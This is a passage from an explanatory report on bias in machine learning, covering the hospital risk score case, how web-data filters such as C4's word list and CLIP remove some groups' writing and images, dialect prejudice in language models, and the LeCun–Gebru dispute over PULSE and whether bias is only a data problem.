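Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have compensated for the score's flaw. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate. The two figures were not significantly different. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

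The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, though the test result makes even that uncertain. The simulations also leave out practical matters that affect enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends. Still, this is a warning for any organisation that relies on human review to catch a model's mistakes. The doctors received background information only on patients already referred to them because of their scores.

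### How the fault came to light

The researchers found the problem from outside the manufacturer, while health systems across the country were using the score. Companies usually keep such models private, so outsiders can measure a disparity but have to guess at its cause. This team had the model's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and records of what later happened to each patient, so they could compare the scores with both cost and illness. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

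The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is much better evidence about the cause than IBM's improvement in face analysis, because only the label changed here.

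The manufacturer's quick confirmation also suggests that it could have found the fault before release. It already had the scores, the diagnoses and enough information on race to run the comparison. Researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on Black patients with the same needs. An audit would have found the problem if someone had asked whether the same cost indicated the same level of illness in every group. Asking that question takes knowledge of health care more than software, even now that tools can search medical datasets for hidden bias.

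### Health systems since 2019

After the study came out, Wyden and another senator, Cory Booker, wrote to executives at major insurers. Obermeyer believes the letters had a great impact, but he told the Senate in February 2024 that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". In June 2026, he discussed the industry's progress since the study in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, a US health policy organisation.

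In his testimony, Obermeyer proposed a check that buyers could run without seeing inside a model. Developers would have to state exactly what their model predicts, so they could no longer sell a cost forecast as a measure of "health needs". The buyer would then test the predictions on independent data, for patients overall and for each protected group. An honestly described cost model could pass this test, but the buyer would at least know what it was buying. (Obermeyer has an interest here, as he co-founded a company, Dandelion Health, that offers such tests free of charge.)

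Hospitals now report more checking for bias. In a US government survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), 71% of hospitals reported using predictive models in 2024. Of those, 87% used them to identify high-risk outpatients, which is close to what Optum's score was for. The share that had checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year, although 21% didn't know whether their hospital had checked any. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers and didn't establish what each check involved. A hospital that compared predicted and actual costs by race could truthfully report that it had checked for bias, even though that check would have missed the bias in Optum's score.

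KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from medical tools that use race. That change could not have corrected the hospital risk score, because the score never used race.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) argues that health systems are still adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect unfairness. It urges their leaders to audit tools before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. Much of this now depends on the health systems because the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

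## Filters on web data: whose writing and pictures are removed

Language models and image models learn from text and pictures from the web, and developers discard most of what they collect before training starts. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied two well-known sets of filters to the same sample of web text, and one kept 13% while the other kept 2.1%. Filters can remove one group's writing more often than another's, much as the hypothetical bank's script removed young and immigrant borrowers by deleting blank credit histories.

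### From a web crawl to training data

Most of this material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web page snapshots. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the developers of the Falcon language model processed it. They first dropped pages from 4.6 million blocked websites and pages whose addresses contained suspicious words. They extracted the text from the rest, used a program to identify the language, and dropped any page whose most likely language scored below 0.65. They then applied further rules to remove low-quality documents and lines, and finally removed duplicates.

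Each step can affect groups unequally. A list of blocked websites may include sex education along with pornography. Removing duplicates can shrink a small language community's share of the collection if that community mostly reposts the same songs and religious texts while a larger one writes new pages. Developers still have good reason to remove them. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Into the LAION's Den* that nearly 30% of one large image collection consisted of duplicates, which can lead a model to reproduce particular pictures exactly.

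Language detectors are unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, so text in them is often removed early, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Even people who write in standard English can lose their pages. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used those pages to work out where the creators were and what they did. They then ran ten language and quality filters on another page from each site. When one common language detector removed its lowest-scoring 5% of pages, sites from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to lose their page as sites from Northern Europe.

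Some of the low-scoring pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained names of people, places or products that lowered their scores. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for differences in topic and length. The true loss may be larger, because the study included only pages that another detector had already rated as probably English.

### C4's list of banned words

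Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and used it to train a language model called T5. They kept only pages that a detector rated as at least 99% likely to be English, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" and otherwise bad words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggested searches. Leaving out a suggestion does little harm, but in C4 a single use of the word "sex" was enough to delete a whole medical article.

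*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%. The researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage. The rest, most of the sample, was the kind of text the list was supposed to catch.

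To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The model assigned each document to the most likely of four categories.

| Dialect category | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

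African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many African Americans. One likely reason for its high removal rate is that the list includes a form of a racial slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without offence, and the list is applied regardless of who is writing.

The 42% figure is uncertain because it depends on a statistical model that may not recognise the dialect reliably. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, showed three native speakers texts from C4 that the same model had marked as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of those about which the model was most confident. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The removal rate for genuine writing in the dialect could therefore be higher or lower than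 42%. All the grammatical features that a second tool detects, such as "he be driving", became rarer after the word list was applied, which at least supports the direction of the result.

The word list also explains only part of the dialect's scarcity. By Deas and colleagues' count, documents marked as African American English made up just 0.11% of the collection even without the list, and 0.07% with it.

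C4's makers could have discovered the disparity before they trained T5, because the dialect model dates from 2016. Outsiders had a harder time because the makers had published the scripts for recreating C4 but not the collection itself, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same word list and three other filters on a crawl from 2024. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men. These figures leave out every sentence that passed all four filters, so they don't show what share of all writing about each group the list would remove.

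Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the study and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That share probably overstates how often the filters were wrong, since the researchers purposely chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

### Scoring text for quality

A word list can't distinguish a good article from an advertisement, so developers also use classifiers that score a page's "quality". For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell random web pages from text it considered good, which came from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The score uses a page's resemblance to those sources as a proxy for quality, but their authors are not a cross-section of the public. In 2016, for example, 71% of Reddit's users were men.

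Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was about one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points greater. Newspapers in an entirely rural county scored about seven points lower than those in an entirely urban one with otherwise similar schools. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

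Topic affected the classifier's scores far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores. In essays by learners of English, the essay question predicted the classifier's score much better than the examiner's mark did.

Lucy and colleagues also found that quality classifiers largely filter by topic. Those trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, and several gave low scores to estate agents and cleaning companies. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Organisations' pages did worse than individuals', although the researchers had expected organisations' more polished writing to do better. One set of rules, from DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 28.3% of organisations'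 pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

The group that loses more can depend on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) searched a web crawl for the names of known people and measured how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
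|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed women's names more often than men's, while both quality filters removed men's names more often. An audit of the word list alone would therefore misrepresent a pipeline that used all three. The figures also describe the people being written about, who may differ from the people writing.

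### Matching pictures to captions

Image models usually learn from pictures paired with "alt text", the description that a website attaches to a picture for people who can't see it. Much alt text is missing, useless or written to attract search engines. To find the pairs that match, developers often use CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, u and v. The filter then calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction:

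similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The filter keeps the pair if the result exceeds a threshold. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this method on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a collection that researchers use to compare filters. They set the threshold at 0.243, which kept the top 30% of pairs.

CLIP was trained on English captions, and 48% of pairs with English captions passed the filter. Filtering raised their share of the collection from 35.5% to about 57%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, even though CLIP was not built to detect offensive material.

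Hong and colleagues also examined 11,000 pictures of single faces. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already scarce. It did not happen to every group, since Black faces passed the filter most often even though white faces were by far the most common. Asian faces passed least often.

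Software guessed all these categories. The gender labels came partly from Amazon's face-analysis service, which had misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women in the 2018 audit. Websites that show some groups more often may also have better captions. The filter audit therefore shows which pictures were removed, but not that CLIP would reject a picture because of who is in it.

### What the filters left in

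The same kind of filter can let harmful material through because it checks only whether a caption fits its picture. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane and Prabhu (2021) found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs that its makers filtered with CLIP. A larger successor, LAION-5B, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

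Birhane and colleagues found that hateful, targeted or aggressive captions were nearly 12% more common in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, than in the smaller LAION-400M, though they made up less than 1% of both. The study ran a hate-speech detector on 12.8 million captions from the larger collection and 3.2 million from the smaller. Some developers had believed that faults in individual examples would matter less as collections grew. One reason for the increase may be that LAION's makers lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection. They also scored pairs for unsafe content using only the picture, so removing pairs with high scores still left some abusive captions.

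CommonPool's makers filtered its text for sexual content, but Hong and colleagues still found 211 explicit captions among about 4,000 from websites that a commercial service had classed as unsafe. They estimate that the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs contains at least six million explicit captions. CLIP filtering removed all but 11 of the 211, although it was not designed to remove sexual content.

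Models trained on the two LAION collections also behaved differently. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports a test in which models chose labels for standard portrait photographs from a list that included "human being" and "criminal". The model trained on LAION-400M labelled 21.2% of Black women's faces "criminal", and the one trained on LAION-2B-en labelled 41.3%. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a later comparison of 14 models. Some large models were more likely to label Black and Latino men "criminal" when trained on the larger collection, but some smaller models were less likely to. The collections differ in size and in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of hateful captions.

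### What models gain and lose

The case for filtering is strong when computing power is limited, because much of the web is advertising, repeated boilerplate, computer code or pornography, and training on it uses up computing time. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models did better after several passes over a small, carefully filtered collection than after one pass over a larger, less filtered one. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), filtering improved a model's results on Romanian versions of three standard benchmarks.

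But better results don't prove that a filter recognises good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality classifiers help mainly by discarding bad text, and that they can reward irrelevant features such as length even while benchmark scores improve. In earlier work, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out abusive text makes models less likely to produce harmful text, but also makes them worse at recognising it and lowers their benchmark scores.

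Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of filtering can disappear as computing power grows. They trained models of various sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained for long enough. The researchers predict that the same will eventually hold for the whole of Common Crawl, but they haven't tested this.

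Mohri and colleagues scored their models on how well they predicted text from C4, educational web pages and computer-generated articles. A model could improve on all of these without getting any better at African American English, and the study didn't measure prejudice, so there may still be reason to discard some writing despite this result.

There is some direct evidence that filters affect how well models serve particular groups. *FineVision* (2025) cites an experiment in which keeping only English image-text pairs worsened a model's cultural knowledge and its performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups. It also raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the filter improved the model.

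Dodge and colleagues infer that models trained on C4 will perform poorly on text from and about minorities. They didn't check this by training one model on data filtered with the word list and another on data without that filter. Gururangan, Lucy, Hong and their colleagues also measured how filters change a collection, but didn't train models on the filtered data.

### A test case: prejudice against a dialect

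In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them, without ever mentioning race. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy".

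Researchers tested twelve versions of five models, including T5 and GPT-4. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When sentencing a hypothetical murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Training with human feedback made models say more positive things about African Americans when asked directly, but had no clear effect on their judgements of the dialect.

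Language models can evidently become prejudiced against African American English without C4's word list. T5 learned from C4, which had lost much of the text marked as that dialect. GPT-2 and RoBERTa learned from other collections, yet the five adjectives they associated most strongly with the dialect were the same as T5's: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". The word list is therefore probably not the full explanation for T5's prejudice.

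Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this subtler prejudice comes from the web itself, including text that parodies Black speakers. They argue that filters and human feedback remove open racism, but that nothing in the usual process removes the subtler kind. Their findings support this explanation, but they didn't test it by varying the training data.

The word list could still make the problem worse if it deletes ordinary writing in the dialect and leaves parodies that contain no banned words, because a model would then learn from a more distorted sample. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the African American English in C4 may reinforce stereotypes or be unsuitable for a model to imitate, although their annotators barely agreed on which texts these were. Researchers could test the word list's effect directly by training the same model on C4 with and without it, then comparing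 how the two versions judge the two dialects. Dodge and colleagues have already published both versions of C4.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can run such an experiment only if they know what the developer filtered. OpenAI described GPT-3's quality classifier in enough detail for Gururangan and colleagues to rebuild it, but many later reports contain less detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filters for harmful material in those on Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several other models. In its report on the Gemma models, Google said only that it used rules and classifiers "to remove harmful or low-quality content".

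The survey dates from March 2025 and covers older models than those now in use, so it doesn't show what the newest reports disclose. It found a trend towards less openness, with recent reports following standard documentation templates but giving generic descriptions. One exception was Dolma, an open collection whose makers published their filters and checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

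Developers' bias tests can also miss the problem. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers commonly test language models for open racism but not for prejudice triggered by dialect. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced CommonPool, reports that when its developers tested their image models on photographs of faces, the models labelled a significant proportion of people as criminals. The paper warns against using the models for any decision about people.

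## The PULSE dispute: is bias only a data problem?

In June 2020, a program called PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. Researchers at Duke University had built it to generate realistic high-resolution faces from low-resolution ones. The picture set off a public argument between the researchers Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru about how much of the harm from machine learning is due to data.

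According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, a demo anyone could run appeared on 19 June, and a user posted the Obama picture the next day. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reports that the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white.

### How PULSE invents a face

A blurred picture contains too little information to recover the original, because a huge number of different faces shrink to the same small picture. Earlier programs learned to minimise the average error per pixel, which made them blend the possible faces into one smooth, blurry one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) instead searched for a single sharp face that shrinks to the picture it was given. It could turn a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for each one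 it received.

The faces come from StyleGAN, a generator that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN converts a list of numbers, z, into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. PULSE starts from random numbers, generates the face G(z), shrinks it with a function D and measures how far the result is from the blurred input, x. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this 100 times. The search succeeds if the difference falls below a small tolerance, ε:

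‖D(G(z)) − x‖ ≤ ε

Some lists of numbers give unrealistic faces, so PULSE also searches close to the region StyleGAN normally draws its inputs from. The formula doesn't depend on who was in the original photograph, so a white man's face counts as correct if it shrinks to the same 256 pixels as Obama's.

### Data or search?

FFHQ could have contributed through StyleGAN. If StyleGAN makes mostly white faces, a search through its outputs will mostly find them. Menon and colleagues quote an analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's pictures showed white people, 13.8% Asian people and 10.1% Black people.

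The search method could have contributed too. Suppose 70% of the faces that match a blurred picture are white and 30% are Black. A program that picks a matching face at random returns a white face 70% of the time, while one that always picks the more common kind returns a white face every time, even though both use the same generator and photographs. PULSE follows neither rule exactly, so only tests could show how much its search mattered.

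The Duke team ran some tests after the criticism. They searched different regions of StyleGAN, in case faces of people of colour were in a region that PULSE never searched. They also tried many random starting points, in case the search kept missing such faces. Neither change seemed to have an effect. They then measured how often the search found any match, using FairFace, a more varied set of photographs. It succeeded for 79.2% of photographs of Black people, 83.4% of those of white people and 90.2% of those of Latino people. White people had the second-lowest rate of seven groups, so failed searches are a poor explanation for why PULSE produced so many white faces. But a white face that matched a Black person's photograph counted as a success, so this test didn't measure the fault that users had noticed.

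Menon and colleagues think the bias came mainly from StyleGAN, but the artist Mario Klingemann suspected PULSE's search method. He told The Verge that he had used the same StyleGAN and the same blurred picture of Obama with a different search method, and had got more non-white faces by starting from different random places. This conflicts with what Menon and colleagues found when they tested different starting points. Their paper gives no figures for that test, and Klingemann showed only a few pictures, so the disagreement remains open.

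Even if the bias came from StyleGAN, its training photographs may not fully explain it. Menon and colleagues note that generators of this type can leave out rarer kinds of picture, which would exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Comparing the share of white people in FFHQ with the 72.6% in StyleGAN's output would help show whether that happened.

The developers missed the problem partly because they tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs that was almost 90% white but was the accepted benchmark for this task. Deborah Raji, co-author of the second face-analysis audit, told The Verge that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding". The team added a discussion of bias to its paper, along with a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and limits. In the card, the team describes the face version of PULSE as purely an art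 project and warns against using it to identify anyone.

### What LeCun and Gebru argued

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ contained mainly white people. He predicted that exactly the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written the 2018 face-analysis audit, was tired of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she replied, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020).

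LeCun answered in a thread of 17 tweets. He said he had meant this particular case, and would have written "only when data is biased" if he had meant every case. He listed five causes of bias that affects society: the data, the features that describe each example, the model's architecture, the objective it learns to meet, and the way people deploy it. He still considered data the primary cause in modern systems. Designers used to choose features by hand, which introduced their own biases, whereas deep learning uses general-purpose architectures that learn features from raw inputs. He didn't think that choosing one of these architectures over another would favour particular types of people. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the model each category equally often during training.

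Much of Gebru's objection concerned how people use the technology. In a tutorial that month, she said many people had understood the need for more diverse datasets, but nothing beyond that. "Fairness is about society as well," she said, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, a column that sides with her. She wanted computer vision researchers to recognise how pervasively people use the technology to marginalise many groups. Even if a better dataset made a face-matching system equally accurate for everyone, police could still use it to marginalise a group, for instance by using it only in one neighbourhood.

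So LeCun could be right about why PULSE produced white faces even though Gebru was right that harm has other causes. LeCun's broader claim about modern systems was more contentious. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that it takes responsibility away from the people who design algorithms. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that showing each category equally often is itself an algorithmic choice. David Ha, a researcher at Google, argued that retraining on unbiased data is not enough while researchers still measure progress on biased benchmarks. PULSE illustrates Ha's point, since the problem didn't show up on its benchmark.

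LeCun closed his thread by asking for a non-emotional discussion, which many readers found condescending towards Gebru, an expert on the subject. He later said he was sorry that the way he communicated had become the story. Gebru replied that it had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". LeCun left Twitter at the end of the month.

### Hooker's case against the data explanation

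A year later, Hooker (2021) gave the most direct answer to LeCun's broader claim in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*. She disputes the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She argues that some model designs do more harm than others, and that changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data.

Part of her case is that repairing data is harder than it sounds. As *Bias in the Machine?*, an article on AI ethics, summarises it, developers must know in advance which sensitive characteristics are linked to the harm, and must have complete and reliable labels for them. Developers rarely have either. The face-analysis audit could report results by skin type only because the researchers had labelled the portraits themselves.

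Hooker also names design choices that can reduce accuracy for under-represented groups, including the length of training and the use of differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, usually by capping each record's effect and adding random noise during training. Under these limits, a model can learn a pattern that appears in ten thousand records much better than one that appears in ten. A developer who adds differential privacy may therefore make the model less accurate for a small group without changing the dataset.

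This example contradicts the idea that a model passes on whatever is in the data unchanged. The data still matters, because the group suffers partly from being rare in it.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to work out which remedy a disparity needs. They split each group's average error into three parts:

- Noise (N): the error that even the best possible rule would make, given what the dataset records about each person.
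- Bias (B): the gap between that best rule and the model's typical prediction. This is the statistical meaning of the word.
- Variance (V): the error that arises because a different random sample of training data would have produced a different model.

The disparity between groups 1 and 2 is then

|(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

Suppose the hypothetical bank forecasts its customers' incomes in thousands of euros and squares each error. Country customers' incomes typically differ by 3 from the best forecast that the bank's records allow, so their noise is 9. The bank's typical forecast for them is 2 away from that best forecast, which gives a bias of 4. The data includes few country customers, so their forecasts vary a lot between training samples, with a variance of 8.

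| | City | Country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Bias | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Variance | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Total error | 6 | 21 | 15 |

More data reduces variance. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of records, four times as many country records will cut the country variance from 8 to 2 and the disparity from 15 to 9. Even unlimited country records would leave a disparity of 7.

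To reduce bias, the bank needs another model, one flexible enough to fit farmers' incomes as well as salaries. If the new model removes the bias for both groups, the disparity falls from 9 to 6. (A more flexible model often has higher variance, so in practice this step may require still more data.)

Most of the remaining disparity is noise, which better measurements could reduce. A farmer's income depends on land and crops, but the bank doesn't record either. If adding this data cuts country noise from 9 to 4, the disparity falls to 1.

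The bank could also equalise the errors by making its forecasts for city customers worse. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless it gets more information or accepts extra bias or variance. They consider making predictions less accurate hard to justify in fields such as intensive care, where a worse prediction can be fatal.

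The three parts add up without weights only for squared errors. Yes-or-no predictions need a weighted sum, because a random change in the model sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Noise and bias are also hard to estimate in real datasets. Most importantly, the method measures error against the label, so it depends on the label being sound. It would not have revealed the fault in the hospital risk score, because the score's cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

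### When more data helps

Chen and colleagues tried their approach on three datasets. In the first, a model used US census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%. But they estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, as well as a gap of about 8 points between men's and women's false positive rates.

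Chen and colleagues then looked for the group with the widest gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the recorded facts explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, and that dividing managers into more specific jobs might help. That would measure the same people better, so it wouldn't require a larger sample.

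The second model read clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients and predicted who would die in hospital. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for white patients. A group's share of the data is evidently a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for that group. Differences in death rates don't explain the result either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates but had very different errors.

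The third model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews and had larger errors for books by women. The researchers think more reviews of women's books could close this gap completely.

### Balancing the data and changing the training

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested something close to LeCun's remedy. They used pictures of people from the COCO dataset, which labels objects, and the imSitu dataset, which labels actions. Models trained on such pictures can exaggerate patterns in them. In imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, but an earlier model predicted "cooking" three times as often for women as for men.

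To measure this exaggeration, Wang and colleagues trained a second program to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman, using only the objects the model had predicted. On COCO, it was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they gave the same kind of program the correct labels, with enough random errors added to match the number of mistakes in the model's predictions, it was right 60.5% of the time. The difference of about 10 percentage points measures how much the model strengthened the link between objects and gender.

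Next they removed pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women. They also tried training that penalized the model whenever another program could detect gender from the model's internal calculations. They tested the two methods separately and together, so the effects of the data and the training can be compared. The table shows how much each model added to the link between labels and gender, in percentage points.

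| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training that penalises gender cues |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| COCO, balanced | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| imSitu, original | 20.5 | 6.6 |
| imSitu, balanced | 21.6 | 4.6 |

Balancing the data alone did not help by this measure. It also cut COCO's training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and the model's accuracy score fell from 53.8 to 42.9. Changing the training method while keeping the original pictures reduced the added link by about half on COCO and two-thirds on imSitu, with only a small loss of accuracy.

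Wang and colleagues suspect that something in the pictures caused the bias. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear with women more often than with men, a model may learn to associate children with cooking and then predict "cooking" too often for women. Balancing men and women within the "cooking" label doesn't remove this pattern, and developers can't balance the number of children if the dataset doesn't label them. The data could therefore have caused the bias even though changing the training was the better remedy.

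### Choices that are neither data nor code

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed about 300 papers on how unfairness enters a system, from the decision to build it to its use. Some found that enlarging a dataset or reducing the difference in base rates between groups doesn't always reduce disparities. Others found that models designed to protect privacy or to withstand small changes in their inputs can be less fair.

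The review also covers a study in which adjusting a model's settings made the model fairer without reducing its accuracy. The most influential setting was regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Chen and colleagues warn that regularisation can increase the error for one group, so a developer would have to test its effect on each group.

Several important choices come before anyone writes code. One is what the model should predict. The makers of the hospital score chose cost. A tax authority choosing whom to audit can predict how much tax each person misreported, or whether the amount exceeds some limit. Black and colleagues cite research in which this choice greatly changed who was selected, although the underlying question was the same. Another choice is whether to build the system at all, and Black and colleagues found very little fairness research on that step.

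Bias also depends on how people use a model, which can't be seen by testing the model alone. In some experiments, online workers who saw an algorithm's advice made less accurate decisions than the algorithm alone, and they used the advice in racially biased ways. In studies of child welfare screening, by contrast, staff reduced the disparity between Black and white children.

### What "originates in data" can mean

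It is fair to attribute a disparity to the data if the same code with a different dataset would have made it much smaller. The hospital risk score meets this test, because changing the label alone removed most of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. PULSE probably meets it too, although LeCun's prediction about Senegal was a thought experiment. The intensive care results show that a developer can't assume every disparity comes from the data, even when one group dominates the dataset.

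A disparity can meet this test and still be remedied by changing the model. In the bank's savings example, adding more farmers to the data or setting a separate threshold for them could have helped, so we can't sensibly say what percentage of the fault was in the data. Blaming the data also doesn't excuse the developers. PULSE's developers chose both the generator and a benchmark that was almost 90% white.

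"Biased data" is also too vague a diagnosis to act on. Black and colleagues describe an exercise in which 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, tried to explain harms in fields such as lending and housing. Several teams blamed biased data and proposed collecting more comprehensive data. A bank that followed this advice could collect thousands of new records when it needed a different label, or one more column about its existing customers.

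## What product teams say about when they find bias

Outsiders found most of the faults described so far. Two researchers tested the face-analysis services, a university team checked the hospital risk score, and users noticed that PULSE made people look white. These cases may not be typical, because the public rarely hears about faults that a team fixes before release. Researchers have therefore asked people who build machine-learning systems how they usually learn of faults.

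The first systematic study of commercial teams was *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. The teams worked on products such as chatbots, web search, image captioning, translation and tutoring software. The researchers then ran an anonymous online survey open to anyone on a team that builds machine-learning products, and 267 people completed enough of it to be counted.

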